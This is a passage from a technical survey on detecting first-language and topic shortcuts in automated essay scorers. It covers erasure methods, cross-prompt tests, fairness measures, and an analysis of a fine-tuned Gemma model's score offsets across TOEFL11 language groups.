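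The probe can then no longer separate the groups. A new probe may still separate them along another direction, so researchers usually repeat the step several times. Kwako and Ormerod suggest this kind of projection to reduce bias in their scorer.

Adversarial training aims to remove the protected attribute while the model is learning. A second network, the adversary, is trained to predict the attribute from the main network's hidden state, while the main network is trained to do its task and make the adversary fail. When the adversary does no better than chance, the attribute seems to be gone from the hidden state.

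Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, checked whether it was. They trained networks on tweets to predict either sentiment or whether the tweet mentioned another user, and used adversaries to hide the author's race, gender or age. The adversaries ended up at about 50%, which was chance. The researchers then fixed the hidden states and trained a new classifier of the same design to recover the attribute:

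| Task | Hidden attribute | Recovered without an adversary | Recovered after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

Adversarial training removed very little information about gender and age, even though the adversary's accuracy suggested complete success. Accuracy at chance shows only that this particular adversary failed to recover the information. An analyst who erases L1 from a scorer should therefore test the result with several newly trained probes, including non-linear ones. Even if they all fail, a stronger probe might succeed.

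Erasure can also remove features that belong to the main task. In *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove that when an attribute is correlated with the main task, as L1 is with essay scores, a probe for that attribute may rely partly on main-task features. This can happen even if the attribute's own features are enough to classify every case correctly, because the main-task features may help the probe separate the cases nearest the boundary by a wider margin.

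The two-number hidden state from before shows the damage. The scorer outputs $p$, so it makes no use of L1. Suppose that the group with $g = +1$ is also more proficient on average, and the probe learns the slanted direction $v = (0.6, 0.8)$ instead of $(0, 1)$. Removing that direction changes the first number, which the scorer still outputs, to

$$p' = p - 0.6\,(0.6p + 0.8g) = 0.64p - 0.48g$$

Before the erasure, two equally proficient writers from different groups got the same score. Afterward, their scores differ by 0.96 points, and the writer from the group that is stronger on average gets the lower one. Retraining the final layer doesn't help, because the hidden state now contains only the mixture $0.8p - 0.6g$.

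In experiments on real and synthetic data, Kumar and colleagues found that repeated projection to remove an attribute destroyed more of the useful features as the correlation with the attribute grew, until the main classifier did no better than guessing. Adversarial training often left about as much of the attribute in the hidden state as ordinary training did. A fall in scoring accuracy after erasure is therefore weak evidence that the scorer was using the writer's first language, because the erasure may have removed evidence of proficiency.

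### Why removing first language also removes proficiency

A better erasure method would solve only some of these problems. If no linear probe could recover any information about L1, every L1 group would have the same average hidden state, since a probe could otherwise use the difference between the averages. With a linear final layer, which most scorers have, the groups would also get the same average score. On TOEFL11, such a scorer would have to give Arabic and German speakers the same average score, although human raters scored the German speakers much higher.

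In the toy model, L1 alone explains 20% of the variance. Even a scorer that measured proficiency without error would no longer explain that 20% once the difference between the groups was removed. It would rate the more proficient group half a point too low on average and the other group half a point too high.

Another option is to require equal averages only among writers with the same human score. That would let the groups differ overall, but it depends on the human scores being fair. Each score level also still covers a range of proficiency.

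Individual features have the same problem. When a Japanese speaker writes "They can get good mark", the missing article reflects the lack of articles in Japanese, but it is also an English mistake that a rater may reasonably count. Horbach and colleagues found that, among Turkish speakers, beginners often leave out "the" or use it only slightly more than other learners do, while medium- and high-band writers overuse it. How often a writer uses "the" is therefore evidence of both first language and proficiency, so removing it to eliminate evidence of one also removes evidence of the other.

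Some traces of a writer's first language have little to do with proficiency, such as grammatically correct phrases that speakers of that language overuse. A human rater probably has no reason to score "As we know" differently from "It is clear that". If a scoring model's output changes with such a phrase, that is much better evidence of a shortcut than a penalty for missing articles.

### Rewriting the same essay in different styles

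Controlled rewriting directly tests whether an essay's style affects its score. The analyst changes the style of an essay while keeping its content, then scores both versions. Because the comparison is between two versions of the same essay, the analyst doesn't need to remove first-language information from the whole dataset or find writers of equal proficiency.

Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, wrote answers to 20 essay questions, 20 mathematics questions and 20 programming tasks. They rewrote each answer in three ways, with grammar errors, in informal language, and in phrasing typical of non-native speakers. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, then graded every version from 1 to 10. The model instruction said to judge only the content and not to penalise grammar, style or non-standard English. For the essays,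 the average number of points lost was:

| Change to the essay | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |

All six penalties were statistically significant. The published effect sizes imply a 95% interval for the non-native phrasing penalty of about 1.1 to 1.6 points for Llama and 0.8 to 1.0 for Qwen, so 20 essays were enough to show a consistent effect on this material. There was almost no penalty in mathematics and programming, except that Qwen deducted 0.40 points for non-native phrasing in mathematics.

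The experiment shows that the models didn't ignore style when told to, but not that they are biased against speakers of a particular first language in a language test, where a lower score for non-standard phrasing can be correct. The researchers also wrote the non-native versions themselves and mixed features from several languages, so the essays may not resemble what learners write. Each question had one human score, which applied to every version of the answer. Human graders given the same instruction might also have penalised the rewritten essays.

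For essay scoring in a second language, human raters should score both versions. If $f$ is the machine score and $y$ the human score, and $a$ and $b$ are two versions of an essay, the quantity of interest is

$$D = \bigl[f(x_a) - f(x_b)\bigr] - \bigl[y_a - y_b\bigr]$$

Suppose version $a$ has errors typical of Japanese speakers and version $b$ has equally serious errors typical of Spanish speakers. If raters give both a 3 and the machine gives them 2.6 and 3.1, then $D$ is −0.5, a penalty that the raters' judgement of the English doesn't explain. A single essay could produce this difference by chance, so the analyst would need to average $D$ over many essays. That average also estimates the L1 offset that fine-tuned scorers can show at the same human score, without the usual doubt about whether the two groups were equally proficient.

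The false sign-offs that Uluslu and colleagues used to mislead Llama would make an even simpler test. Adding a Spanish or Italian name and address to the end of an essay changes the writer's apparent first language and almost nothing else. Human raters have no reason to change the score, so any consistent change in the machine's score comes from the added clue. This test would detect only reliance on explicit clues, because a scorer could be unaffected by names but still respond to phrasing.

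Content is easier to hold fixed in speech, because people with different accents can read the same script, as in a University of Washington study from November 2026. In writing, changing the style means changing the words. A language model that rewrites an essay may also improve the argument, shorten the text or add its own stylistic patterns. An analyst can check the length of both versions, ask raters to compare their content without scoring the language, and run native language identification on both to confirm that the apparent first language has changed.

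## Testing the scorer on prompts it has not seen

A cross-prompt test trains the scorer on some prompts and tests it on others, where anything it learned about the training topics is of little use. This avoids the problems with changing the scorer's inputs. Deleting the prompt label leaves the topic in the essay, and masking the topic words removes vocabulary that a writing test should measure.

Suppose that the better essays about tour guides tend to mention itineraries, and a scorer learns to reward the word. Calculating quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) on the tour-guide essays alone doesn't reveal the problem, because the word does separate strong essays from weak ones on that prompt. But hardly anyone writing about the future of cars mentions itineraries, so the scorer has to rely on other features to score those essays.

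### How to run a leave-one-prompt-out test

The usual design uses each prompt once as the test:

1. Set aside all the essays on one prompt.
2. Train the scorer on the essays on the other prompts, and use only those essays to choose its settings. On the eight prompts of the ASAP school essays, Li and Ng trained on six, tuned the settings on a seventh and tested on the eighth.
3. Score the essays on the held-out prompt and calculate QWK for that prompt alone.
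4. Repeat for every prompt and average the results.

The analyst should again keep each person's essays on one side of the split, and should hold out prompts on similar topics together. Two of the TOEFL11 prompts are about young people, so training a scorer on essays from one exposes it to much of the vocabulary of the other.

The average alone doesn't show how much the scorer relied on topic, because some prompts are harder to score than others even with plenty of training essays. A second version of the scorer provides the comparison. The analyst trains it on the same number of essays but includes some on the target prompt, then tests both versions on the same remaining essays. For prompt $p$, the loss from not having seen it is

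$$\Delta_p = \text{QWK}\bigl(y_p, f_{+p}(x_p)\bigr) - \text{QWK}\bigl(y_p, f_{-p}(x_p)\bigr)$$

where $f_{+p}$ is the version with training essays on the prompt and $f_{-p}$ the version without.

### What a drop on new prompts measures

A small invented model shows what goes into this loss. Let the human score equal proficiency, with a variance of 1. A general text measure $T$, such as variety of sentence structure, equals proficiency plus random error with a variance of 1. A topical measure $W$, such as the number of apt words about guided tours, also equals proficiency plus an independent error of the same size. A regression trained on tour-guide essays predicts

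$$\hat y = \frac{T + W}{3}$$

and explains 0.667 of the variance. On a new prompt, nobody uses the tour-guide words. If $W$ is then 0 for everyone, the prediction becomes $T/3$ and explains only 0.444. A regression trained on $T$ alone would have predicted $T/2$ and explained 0.5 on either prompt.

So the scorer loses 0.222 on the new prompt. Most of this (0.167) comes from losing the information that the topical words carried. The other 0.056 arises because the scorer relied on those words in training and learned to give the general measure too little weight.

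The test shows that the scorer depended on something specific to the prompt, but it doesn't prove that the scorer was doing something wrong. If raters reward a well-chosen example, topical vocabulary is evidence of good writing, and a scorer that wasn't trained on the topic can't recognise it. The same words are much weaker evidence if candidates memorised them from a preparation book. To find out what the scorer depended on, an analyst has to look at the features or the essays.

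### Early cross-prompt tests

Zesch and colleagues (2015) sorted essay features by how much they depend on the task, and found that models using the task-independent ones transferred better to new tasks. In *TDNN*, Jin and colleagues (2018) tested several neural networks on ASAP prompts that the networks had not been trained on. A network that processed the words of the essay had a QWK below 0.3 on two of the eight prompts. A simpler model that used measurements such as essay length, spelling errors and clauses per sentence was more stable. Jin and colleagues suggest that complex models may learn signals specific to particular prompts.

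Their own method has two stages. First, the simple model scores the essays on the new prompt, and the method keeps those with very low or very high scores. A neural network then trains on these essays as if the scores were correct, to learn what a good answer to this prompt looks like. The best variant had an average QWK at least 25% higher than any of the four systems they compared it with.

This comparison favours their method, because it was the only one to use essays from the new prompt, though without human scores. Its second stage is designed to learn topical cues, and it learns them from ratings based on features such as length and spelling. A good result therefore shows that a scorer can adapt to a new prompt without human scores for that prompt, but not that it avoided relying on topic before it adapted.

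### What Li and Ng's feature experiments show

By 2024, most cross-prompt scorers combined a neural network with a list of hand-designed features. Li and Ng dropped the part that learns from the text itself and gave a small network only the features. They started with 111 inputs from earlier systems and then added 1,424 of their own. They also tried a filter that discards any feature whose correlation with the score in the training essays is too low. The average QWK on unseen ASAP prompts was:

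| Features | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| Existing | 0.648 | 0.677 |
| Existing and new | 0.623 | 0.698 |

The best neural system they compared reached 0.687. Their own system led it by 0.011, scoring higher on five prompts and lower on three. With only eight prompts, the standard error of that difference, calculated here from the published results, is about 0.024, so the two systems are roughly tied. The filter's effect is much clearer, as it improved the full feature set on all eight prompts.

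The experiment doesn't establish that the added features were specific to the training prompts and that the filter removed them. Of the 1,424 new inputs, 902 count pairs of neighbouring parts of speech and 218 concern pronouns. Only 300 count particular words, namely the 100 most frequent in the training essays, many of which are presumably words like "the" and "and". Li and Ng attribute the drop to noisy features, which can hurt a model on familiar prompts too.

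The filter also doesn't check whether a feature works on more than one prompt. It could keep a word that predicts the score extremely well on one training prompt and drop a feature that works modestly on all of them. To test for prompt-specific features, an analyst could add only the word counts and compare the effect on familiar and unfamiliar prompts. A filter designed to exclude prompt-specific features would keep those whose correlation with the score is similar on every training prompt.

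Essay length seems to be most of what transfers to a new prompt. The features most closely correlated with the score include counts of different words, syllables, long or difficult words, and sentences, and Li and Ng note that all of these tend to rise with essay length. Longer essays get higher scores on most prompts, so a scorer that mainly rewards length can do well on a prompt it has never seen.

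### Normalising features with the new prompt's essays

Many of Li and Ng's inputs also contain information about the new prompt. They rescaled 86 of the existing features within each prompt, using

$$x' = \frac{x - \min_p}{\max_p - \min_p}$$

where $\min_p$ and $\max_p$ are the lowest and highest values among the essays on prompt $p$, including the prompt under test. This makes a big difference for length. Lee, Liang and Wu (2025), in *Composable Cross-prompt Essay Scoring by Merging Models*, give average lengths for the ASAP prompts that range from 106 to 725 words. An essay of 300 words is very long for one prompt and short for another, and a scorer can't know which without information about the new prompt. Rescaling supplies it.

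Eltanbouly, Albatarni and Elsayed (2025), in *TRATES*, object that in real scoring the distribution of features on an unseen prompt can't be assumed to be known. They rescale with the minimum and maximum from the training essays instead. A test provider that marks thousands of essays in one batch could rescale within the prompt, but it couldn't do so for the first candidate to receive a new question. Each candidate's score would also depend on who else answered the prompt, so rescaling would make essays from an unusually strong group look average.

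### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Eltanbouly and colleagues use a language model to turn each scoring rubric into short questions, such as how well the essay states its thesis. The same model answers every question about every essay with high, medium or low. A small neural network combines these answers with general measures of the writing and four facts about the task: its genre, the expected length, the length of any source text and the students' school year. The network predicts scores for eight traits, such as organisation and word choice, but not an overall score.

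In *Towards Prompt Generalization* (2025), Do, Park and colleagues run a grammar corrector on each essay and give the scorer both the original and the corrected version, with the corrections marked. They reason that grammar depends much less on the question than content does. Adding this step to an existing method raised QWK for conventions, which cover spelling and punctuation, from 0.450 to 0.472. But the overall score didn't improve, and the average gain of 0.005 is smaller than the variation between training runs.

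In *Activations as Features*, Chi, Wang and colleagues (2025) train linear probes to predict an essay's score from a language model's internal numbers, without retraining the model. For Llama 2 7B, an open-weight model from 2023, they train one probe for each of its 1,024 attention heads, the components that combine information from different parts of a text. The published results come from whichever head did best on the test essays, which makes them too optimistic. Chi and colleagues say that the comparison doesn't show their method to be better than earlier ones.

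These papers average over different sets of scores. The trait column below puts them on the same basis, using new calculations from the published results where necessary:

| Method | Overall score | Average of eight traits | Main caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Ng, filtered features | 0.698 | 0.529 | Rescales features within the new prompt |
| Do and colleagues, grammar correction | 0.670 | 0.581 | Gain is within the variation between runs |
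| Eltanbouly and colleagues, questions from rubrics | not tested | 0.595 | Result depends on the language model used |
| Chi and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | 0.709 | 0.646 | Chooses the best head on the test essays |

Performance on the overall score has stayed close to 0.70 for unseen ASAP prompts, whereas the best scorers trained and tested on the same prompts slightly exceed 0.80. Much of that gap probably comes from what a scorer can learn only from essays on the same prompt, although the systems also differ in other ways. Performance on the individual traits has improved more.

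ASAP's American school essays are also a poor guide to second-language tests. Eltanbouly and colleagues ran a more relevant test on ELLIPSE, a corpus of about 6,500 essays by English-language learners on 44 prompts. They held out four prompts at a time, and the same rubric applied to every prompt. The average QWK over six traits was 0.53, compared with 0.46 for a version without the questions from the rubric. QWK for individual prompts ranged from 0.25 to 0.87. With about 150 essays per prompt, some of that spread is noise, but an average of 0.53 doesn't guarantee a usable result on a new prompt. The human raters didn't agree closely either, with a kappa below 0.6.

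### Phrases that belong to one prompt

A scorer might be able to separate language tied to a topic from language that is useful on any prompt. *Lexical Bundle Frequency as a Construct-Relevant Candidate Feature in Automated Scoring* tried this on 1,225 TOEFL11 essays, using recurring sequences of three to nine words. It found 151 sequences that each occurred in essays on only one prompt, and 132 that occurred in essays on at least two. The single-prompt sequences may not come from the prompt's wording, since writers on the same topic can independently use the same phrase.

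Essays at different levels used the single-prompt phrases at similar rates overall, but high-band essays used the more general phrases at the lowest rate. Adding the rates for both kinds of phrase and their total to a scorer raised QWK from 0.731 to 0.746 and put about 23 more essays in the right band.

This improvement doesn't show which kind of phrase helped, because the study added the different kinds together. It also doesn't show whether the scorer would improve on a new prompt. The training and test sets had the same mix of languages and score levels, but the study didn't separate them by prompt, so the scorer could train on essays answering the same prompts it was tested on.

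Single-prompt phrases would be a problem in a proper cross-prompt test, because nobody can list them for a new prompt until enough people have answered it. The count would be zero for everyone, as with the topical measure in the invented model, unless the analyst built a new list from the new prompt's unscored essays. The general phrases are easier to carry over, but according to the study, some of them may still be topical because two of the prompts are about young people.

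### When a scorer should use the prompt

A scorer that doesn't use the prompt can't detect an essay that fails to answer it. The aim is therefore to have the scorer compare the essay with the prompt, without basing the score on patterns it learned from past answers to that prompt instead of on the essay itself.

Li and Ng include four features that do this. A language model turns the question and the essay into lists of numbers, called embeddings, that represent their meaning. The first feature multiplies the two lists together,

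$$s = e(\text{essay}) \cdot e(\text{prompt})$$

and is high when they are about similar things. The others are the highest, lowest and average values for the individual sentences. All four work on a new prompt without any scored essays, because they need only the text of the question. They can be fooled, though, since an essay that keeps repeating the question will presumably look very relevant.

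Chi and colleagues tested how much the question matters by removing it from the language model's input and training new probes. With Llama 2, the average QWK on unseen prompts fell from 0.652 to 0.576. This drop can't be due to the scorer having memorised the average score for each prompt, as it could be in an ordinary ablation test, because the probes' training included no scores for the test prompt. The question must have helped the model in some other way.

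The question probably does more than help the model check relevance. Without it, QWK fell by 0.05 for prompt adherence, the trait that measures relevance most directly, but by 0.16 for conventions. The comparison is rough because the raters scored these two traits on different ASAP prompts. Still, judging spelling and punctuation should not require the question. The model may also use the question to infer the genre and school level, which would help it apply the right standard.

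A more direct check on a scorer that receives the prompt as text would be to score each essay twice, first with its own prompt and then with a different one. If the scorer checks relevance, any wrong prompt should lower a good essay's score. If it has learned that essays on a particular prompt usually get high marks, attaching that prompt could raise the score of an essay that doesn't answer it.

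### Other genres and rubrics

A scorer that does well on new prompts from the same test can do badly on prompts from another test. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a newer open-weight model, on ASAP essays. Its average QWK was 0.601 on unseen ASAP prompts and 0.401 on eight prompts from the PERSUADE corpus.

They also tried training a separate version on each ASAP prompt and combining the versions afterwards:

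$$\theta = \theta_0 + \sum_j \lambda_j \tau_j$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the original model's parameters, $\tau_j$ is the change to them from training on prompt $j$, and $\lambda_j$ is the weight given to that change. The method uses 64 unscored essays on the new prompt to search for weights that make the model confident about each essay while spreading its scores roughly as human raters did on the training prompts. This made no difference on ASAP, where the average was 0.602, but raised the PERSUADE average to 0.512. Two older neural methods did better than a merged model on ASAP and worse on PERSUADE, so a ranking based on one collection of prompts may not hold for another.

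Genre labels don't fully explain which prompts are difficult. The merged Llama model, trained on ASAP, averaged 0.64 on PERSUADE's four argumentative prompts and 0.38 on its four source-based ones, even though ASAP has four prompts that ask students to respond to a source text and only two that ask for an argument. This may be because the source-based tasks in the two collections have little in common. Responses to them average 106 to 173 words in ASAP and 330 to 455 in PERSUADE.

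Most cross-prompt tests keep the scoring criteria the same or similar. In *When Rubrics Change*, Kumar, Wittawatolarn and colleagues (2026) changed the criteria, using 500 PERSUADE essays that people had scored on six aspects of critical thinking, such as the use of counterarguments. Each aspect had its own rubric. They trained a Llama model on four of the rubrics and tested it on the other two, with new essays. It matched the human score, on a five-level scale, only 40% of the time. GPT-5, which received the new rubric but no training on the task, matched it 53% of the time. A provider that revises its rubric therefore needs to test the scorer again, even if the scorer has worked well on many new prompts under the old rubric.

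### A first-language shortcut can carry over to new prompts

A cross-prompt test stops a scorer from using what it learned about a topic, but the scorer can still use what it learned about first languages, because the same ones usually occur in both the training and the test essays. In TOEFL11, a scorer that used only the prompt label would get a QWK of 0 on each new prompt. One that used only the first-language (L1) label gets 0.22 on the whole corpus. It should keep most of that on a new prompt, and so look stable across prompts, because it ignores the writing and German speakers will probably still outscore Arabic speakers.

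Gayed's scorer had similar results on eight prompts it had never seen, but it still scored European-language speakers higher than East Asian ones in the same band. Lee and colleagues warn that a model adapted to a new prompt by their method could still favour writers with a particular first language. Making a scorer less dependent on topic might even increase this risk if it shifts weight from content to grammatical features, which vary with the writer's first language.

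An analyst can apply the same design to first languages, for instance by training the scorer without essays by Japanese speakers and then testing it on essays they wrote. The scorer can't have learned an average score for that group. It may still have learned one for Korean speakers and apply it to Japanese speakers whose English has similar features, so the analyst should hold out related languages together, as with related prompts.

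## Comparing first-language groups at the same human score

If a scoring model never receives the writer's first language (L1) as an input, analysts can't test the effect of L1 by removing it. They can instead take essays that human raters scored the same and check whether the model's average score differs between L1 groups.

This comparison needs only each writer's human score, machine score and L1, so it works even for a commercial scorer that outsiders can't retrain. It can also expose a shortcut that an ablation test misses. In the toy model with the question-mark feature, removing the L1 label didn't change accuracy, but equally proficient writers from the two groups got scores 0.67 points apart on average. Comparing the groups at the same human score would reveal that gap.

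### Three measures of a difference between groups

*The many dimensions of algorithmic fairness in educational applications* (Loukina, Madnani and Zechner, 2019) defines three measures. Each is the share of variation ($R^2$) that first language (L1) accounts for in a regression. Here, $S$ is the machine score, $H$ is the human score, and $\sim$ means "predicted from".

| Measure | Question | Calculation |
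|---|---|---|
| Overall score accuracy (OSA) | Are the machine's errors larger for some groups? | $R^2[(S-H)^2 \sim \text{L1}]$ |
| Overall score difference (OSD) | Does the machine score some groups higher or lower than raters do? | $R^2[S-H \sim \text{L1}]$ |
| Conditional score difference (CSD) | Does it do so among people with the same human score? | $R^2[S-H \sim H + \text{L1}] - R^2[S-H \sim H]$ |

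The names are a little misleading, because zero is the best result on all three, including accuracy.

An example with two scorers and eight invented essays shows how the measures can disagree. The first scorer doesn't use the writer's first language but pulls scores toward the middle, turning a 1 into 1.5 and a 3 into 2.5. The second gives each essay the average score of its writer's first-language group.

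| | Group A | Group B | OSA | OSD | CSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human scores | 2, 3, 3, 3 | 1, 1, 1, 2 | | | |
| Scorer that avoids extremes | 2, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 | 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 2 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Scorer that uses group averages | 2.75 for all | 1.25 for all | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |

Both scorers have the same average squared error. The one that avoids extremes scores group A 0.375 points too low on average, but only because group A has more top essays. It gives a 2 to both of the essays that raters scored 2. The scorer that uses group averages has no overall difference, so its shortcut shows up only in the conditional score difference, where it gives 2.75 to the group A essay that raters scored 2 and 1.25 to the group B essay with the same human score.

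None of the three measures shows which group gains, or by how many points. An analyst should therefore report the average differences as well. *Unveiling the Tapestry of Automated Essay Scoring* (2024) applies the three measures to essays and also compares the groups' average absolute error in score points.

### Simulated scorers

To see how the measures behave, Loukina and colleagues built artificial scorers whose use of the speaker's first language they knew in advance. Their data were 26,710 responses to a test of spoken English from speakers of six first languages. Raters scored each response from 1 to 4. German speakers averaged 3.35 and Japanese speakers 2.29.

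| Simulated scorer | Correlation with human scores | OSD | CSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 0.00 | 0.189 | none |
| Human score with a little random error | 0.97 | 0.012 | none |
| Human score with more random error | 0.83 | 0.058 | none |
| Speaker's home country and test country only | 0.44 | 0.002 | 0.207 |

"None" means no statistically significant effect. The scorer that used only countries serves as a confound-only baseline because country is closely related to L1. It looks the fairest of the four on overall score difference, and only the conditional measure shows that it is unfair. When the researchers used a subset with the same distribution of human scores in every group, L1 had no significant effect on the other three scorers by any measure.

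Test providers often use a simpler check, the standardised mean difference. It converts human and machine scores to z-scores and averages the difference between them for each group. The 2012 framework by Williamson and others treats a result beyond 0.1 in either direction as a concern. The scorer with a correlation of 0.83 failed this check, with −0.13 for German speakers and 0.11 for Japanese speakers, even though it had no information about L1. It made larger errors at the ends of the scale, where many of those speakers were. An investigation into how it handled German speech would have found no problem there. Loukina and colleagues say that the remedy would be a more accurate scorer.

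When ETS researchers asked GPT-4o to score school essays without showing it any scored examples, it gave Asian American students lower scores than human raters did. The Hechinger Report suggests that this may be partly because GPT-4o gave few 6s, the top score, which human raters had given to many of those students. The comparison was by ethnicity, so it doesn't directly concern first language.

### Results on real speech and essay scorers

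Loukina and colleagues also tested a real scorer, a regression on 77 measurements of pronunciation, fluency, grammar and vocabulary. Its scores had a correlation of 0.71 with human scores. First language explained 1.7% of the variation in its error overall, and 6.2% after controlling for the human score.

The scorer rated German speakers 0.11 points too low overall relative to Spanish speakers, but 0.16 points too high at the same human score. Many German speakers had top scores, which the scorer tended to reduce, so their advantage at each level did not show in the average. Japanese speakers showed no significant overall difference from Spanish speakers, but the scorer rated them 0.33 points lower at the same human score.

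Training a separate model for each L1 removed the overall difference but more than doubled the conditional difference, to 13.5%. A developer who checked only group averages would probably prefer these models, even though they use L1 directly.

Speakers with the same human score were not necessarily equally proficient, because the human scores are an imperfect measure. Most responses had only one rating, and where two raters scored the same response, their scores had a correlation of 0.66.

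For French certification essays, Wilkens and colleagues found no bias by first language, gender or task on their main corpus with any of the three measures. They tested for a task effect by replacing L1 with the task. They also found no bias on a separate corpus meant to test how well the models generalise. But on the essays where raters agreed least, first language accounted for up to 20% of the variation in OSA, 15% in OSD and 11% in CSD, depending on the model. They call this bias small, although 11% is more than the 6.2% for the speech scorer.

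### Gemma's scores on the whole of TOEFL11

The most detailed comparison for a current type of essay scorer is Gayed's test of the fine-tuned Gemma model. The model's two training prompts, one about cooperation and one about choosing subjects for interest or for a career, don't appear in TOEFL11. Gemma scored each essay in half-point steps, and Gayed converted these scores to TOEFL11's low, medium and high bands.

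The new prompts seemed to have little effect on Gemma's accuracy. QWK was 0.702 overall and ranged from 0.677 on the prompt about taking risks to 0.730 on the one about the future of cars. Differences in accuracy between prompts were no larger than chance would produce. QWK was 0.716 on the two prompts closest in theme to the training prompts and 0.698 on the other six, so there was little sign that Gemma depended on familiar topics.

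An earlier test of the same model design reached 0.828 on new essays about the training prompts. However, that test used the full scale instead of three bands, so the difference between 0.828 and 0.702 doesn't measure how much Gemma's performance dropped on unfamiliar prompts. Measuring that drop would require a version of Gemma trained partly on TOEFL11 prompts.

To compare L1 groups, Gayed calculated a within-band offset for each. The calculation takes every essay's machine score, subtracts the average machine score in the same human band, and divides by the standard deviation in that band. For group $g$ with $n_g$ essays, the offset is the average result:

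$$\text{offset}_g = \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g}\frac{S_i - \bar S_{b(i)}}{s_{b(i)}}$$

where $b(i)$ is the human band of essay $i$, and $\bar S$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of machine scores in that band. The accuracy columns show the share of essays from each human band that Gemma also placed there:

| First language | Within-band offset | Accuracy, medium band | Accuracy, high band | Essays in training data |
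|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | +0.55 | 63.6% | 85.6% | 26 |
| French | +0.32 | 76.4% | 79.3% | 23 |
| Hindi | +0.29 | 79.3% | 79.8% | 13 |
| Spanish | +0.11 | 84.2% | 75.1% | 52 |
| Turkish | −0.01 | 86.7% | 74.4% | 9 |
| Italian | −0.01 | 83.9% | 70.6% | 5 |
| Telugu | −0.10 | 89.2% | 68.6% | 7 |
| Chinese | −0.23 | 89.4% | 57.5% | 83 |
| Arabic | −0.24 | 89.8% | 59.3% | 30 |
| Japanese | −0.34 | 91.9% | 51.6% | 50 |
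| Korean | −0.34 | 88.5% | 57.7% | 56 |

The writer's first language accounts for about 8% of the variation in machine scores within bands, as calculated here from the offsets. The order of the groups was nearly the same in every band, with rank correlations between 0.88 and 0.96.

Gayed describes the pattern mainly as a gap between speakers of the four European languages, who scored higher, and speakers of the three East Asian ones. On the five-point scale, the gap was 0.33 points among medium essays, 0.30 among high essays and 0.21 among low ones. But some languages don't fit this division well, since Hindi speakers had a larger positive offset than Spanish speakers, and Italian speakers had almost none.

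The offsets are also relative to the average for all eleven groups, so they can't show whether Gemma scored German speakers too high, Korean speakers too low, or both. Whether the pattern is bias depends on how much proficiency varies within each wide band.

### How one offset produces opposite accuracy patterns

Gemma was much more accurate for Japanese speakers than for German speakers in the medium band, and much less accurate in the high band. A single shift in scores explains both results, so they don't show that Gemma was good at scoring different kinds of essay for each group.

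The medium band ends at 3.5 and the high band starts at 4. If a scorer adds half a point for one group, an essay that deserves 3.5 moves into the high band and counts as an error, while one that deserves 4 moves to 4.5 and stays in the high band. If the scorer subtracts half a point instead, the essay that deserves 3.5 stays in the medium band, and the one that deserves 4 falls into the medium band and counts as an error.

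The direction of the errors supports this explanation. Gayed doesn't report the direction of the medium-band errors for each language, but the published figures are enough to calculate it because each group's QWK depends on it. All 150 errors on German speakers' medium essays put the essays in the high band. Of the 55 errors on Japanese speakers' medium essays, between 29 and 41 put the essays in the low band.

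Overall accuracy almost completely hides the offset. It was similar for German speakers (76.5%) and Japanese speakers (79.1%) because gains in one band made up for losses in another. A provider that compared only overall accuracy would see a small advantage for Japanese speakers, whose offset was one of the two lowest.

QWK for separate groups is also hard to interpret. It was 0.531 for German speakers and 0.679 for Japanese speakers, but most of this gap comes from the spread of scores. Very few German speakers wrote low-scoring essays, so chance alone would produce less disagreement in their group, and the same number of errors lowers QWK more. If chance disagreement were as high as in the Japanese group, the German group's QWK would be about 0.64.

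The effect on individual candidates depends on the band. Among essays that raters placed in the high band, Gemma lowered 44% of those by East Asian speakers to medium, compared with 21% of those by speakers of European languages (new calculations from the accuracy table). In the low band, it raised 34% of the East Asian group's essays to medium. It raised 52% of the European group's essays, all but two of them to medium.

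Gemma's two largest errors in the corpus were essays by French speakers that human raters scored low and Gemma scored high. Gayed read them and found mostly competent writing that broke off in mid-sentence. The raters may have seen something that the corpus doesn't preserve, so an analyst should read the largest disagreements before attributing them to scorer error.

### Whether the training data explains the offset

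Gayed checked whether Gemma favoured speakers of languages that were common in its training data and found that it didn't. Korean and Spanish speakers had written nearly the same number of training essays but had offsets of opposite sign, and Chinese speakers, who had written the most, had a negative offset. Across the eleven languages, the correlation between the number of training essays and the offset was −0.43, which is not statistically significant.

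This makes unfamiliarity with particular languages an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't rule out a shortcut learned from the training data. Such a shortcut depends on how strongly L1 is linked to the score. If the 56 Korean speakers in the training set mostly had low scores and the 26 German speakers mostly had high ones, Gemma could have learned to associate features of their writing with those scores. Comparing the offsets with each group's average human score in the training set would be a better check, and retraining Gemma on a set with the same scores in each L1 group would be better still.

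The offsets closely follow each group's average human band in TOEFL11, with a correlation of 0.91 (calculated here from the two published tables). A scorer that moved its predictions towards group averages would produce this pattern, but so would real differences in proficiency between groups within the same band. Group averages don't fully explain the offsets, because Italian and Chinese speakers have almost the same average band but offsets of −0.01 and −0.23.

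A second fine-tuned model also gave German speakers relatively high scores. Gayed reports that Liu, Qi and Lu, in *Enhancing GPT-based automated essay scoring* (2025), trained GPT-3.5 on 2,640 TOEFL11 essays by speakers of Chinese, French, German and Spanish, then tested it on 220 essays from each group. The model was more lenient than the human raters for all four groups, and the gap was largest for German speakers (standardised mean difference 0.29). The raters had placed four of the German speakers' essays in the low band, and the model scored all four as medium.

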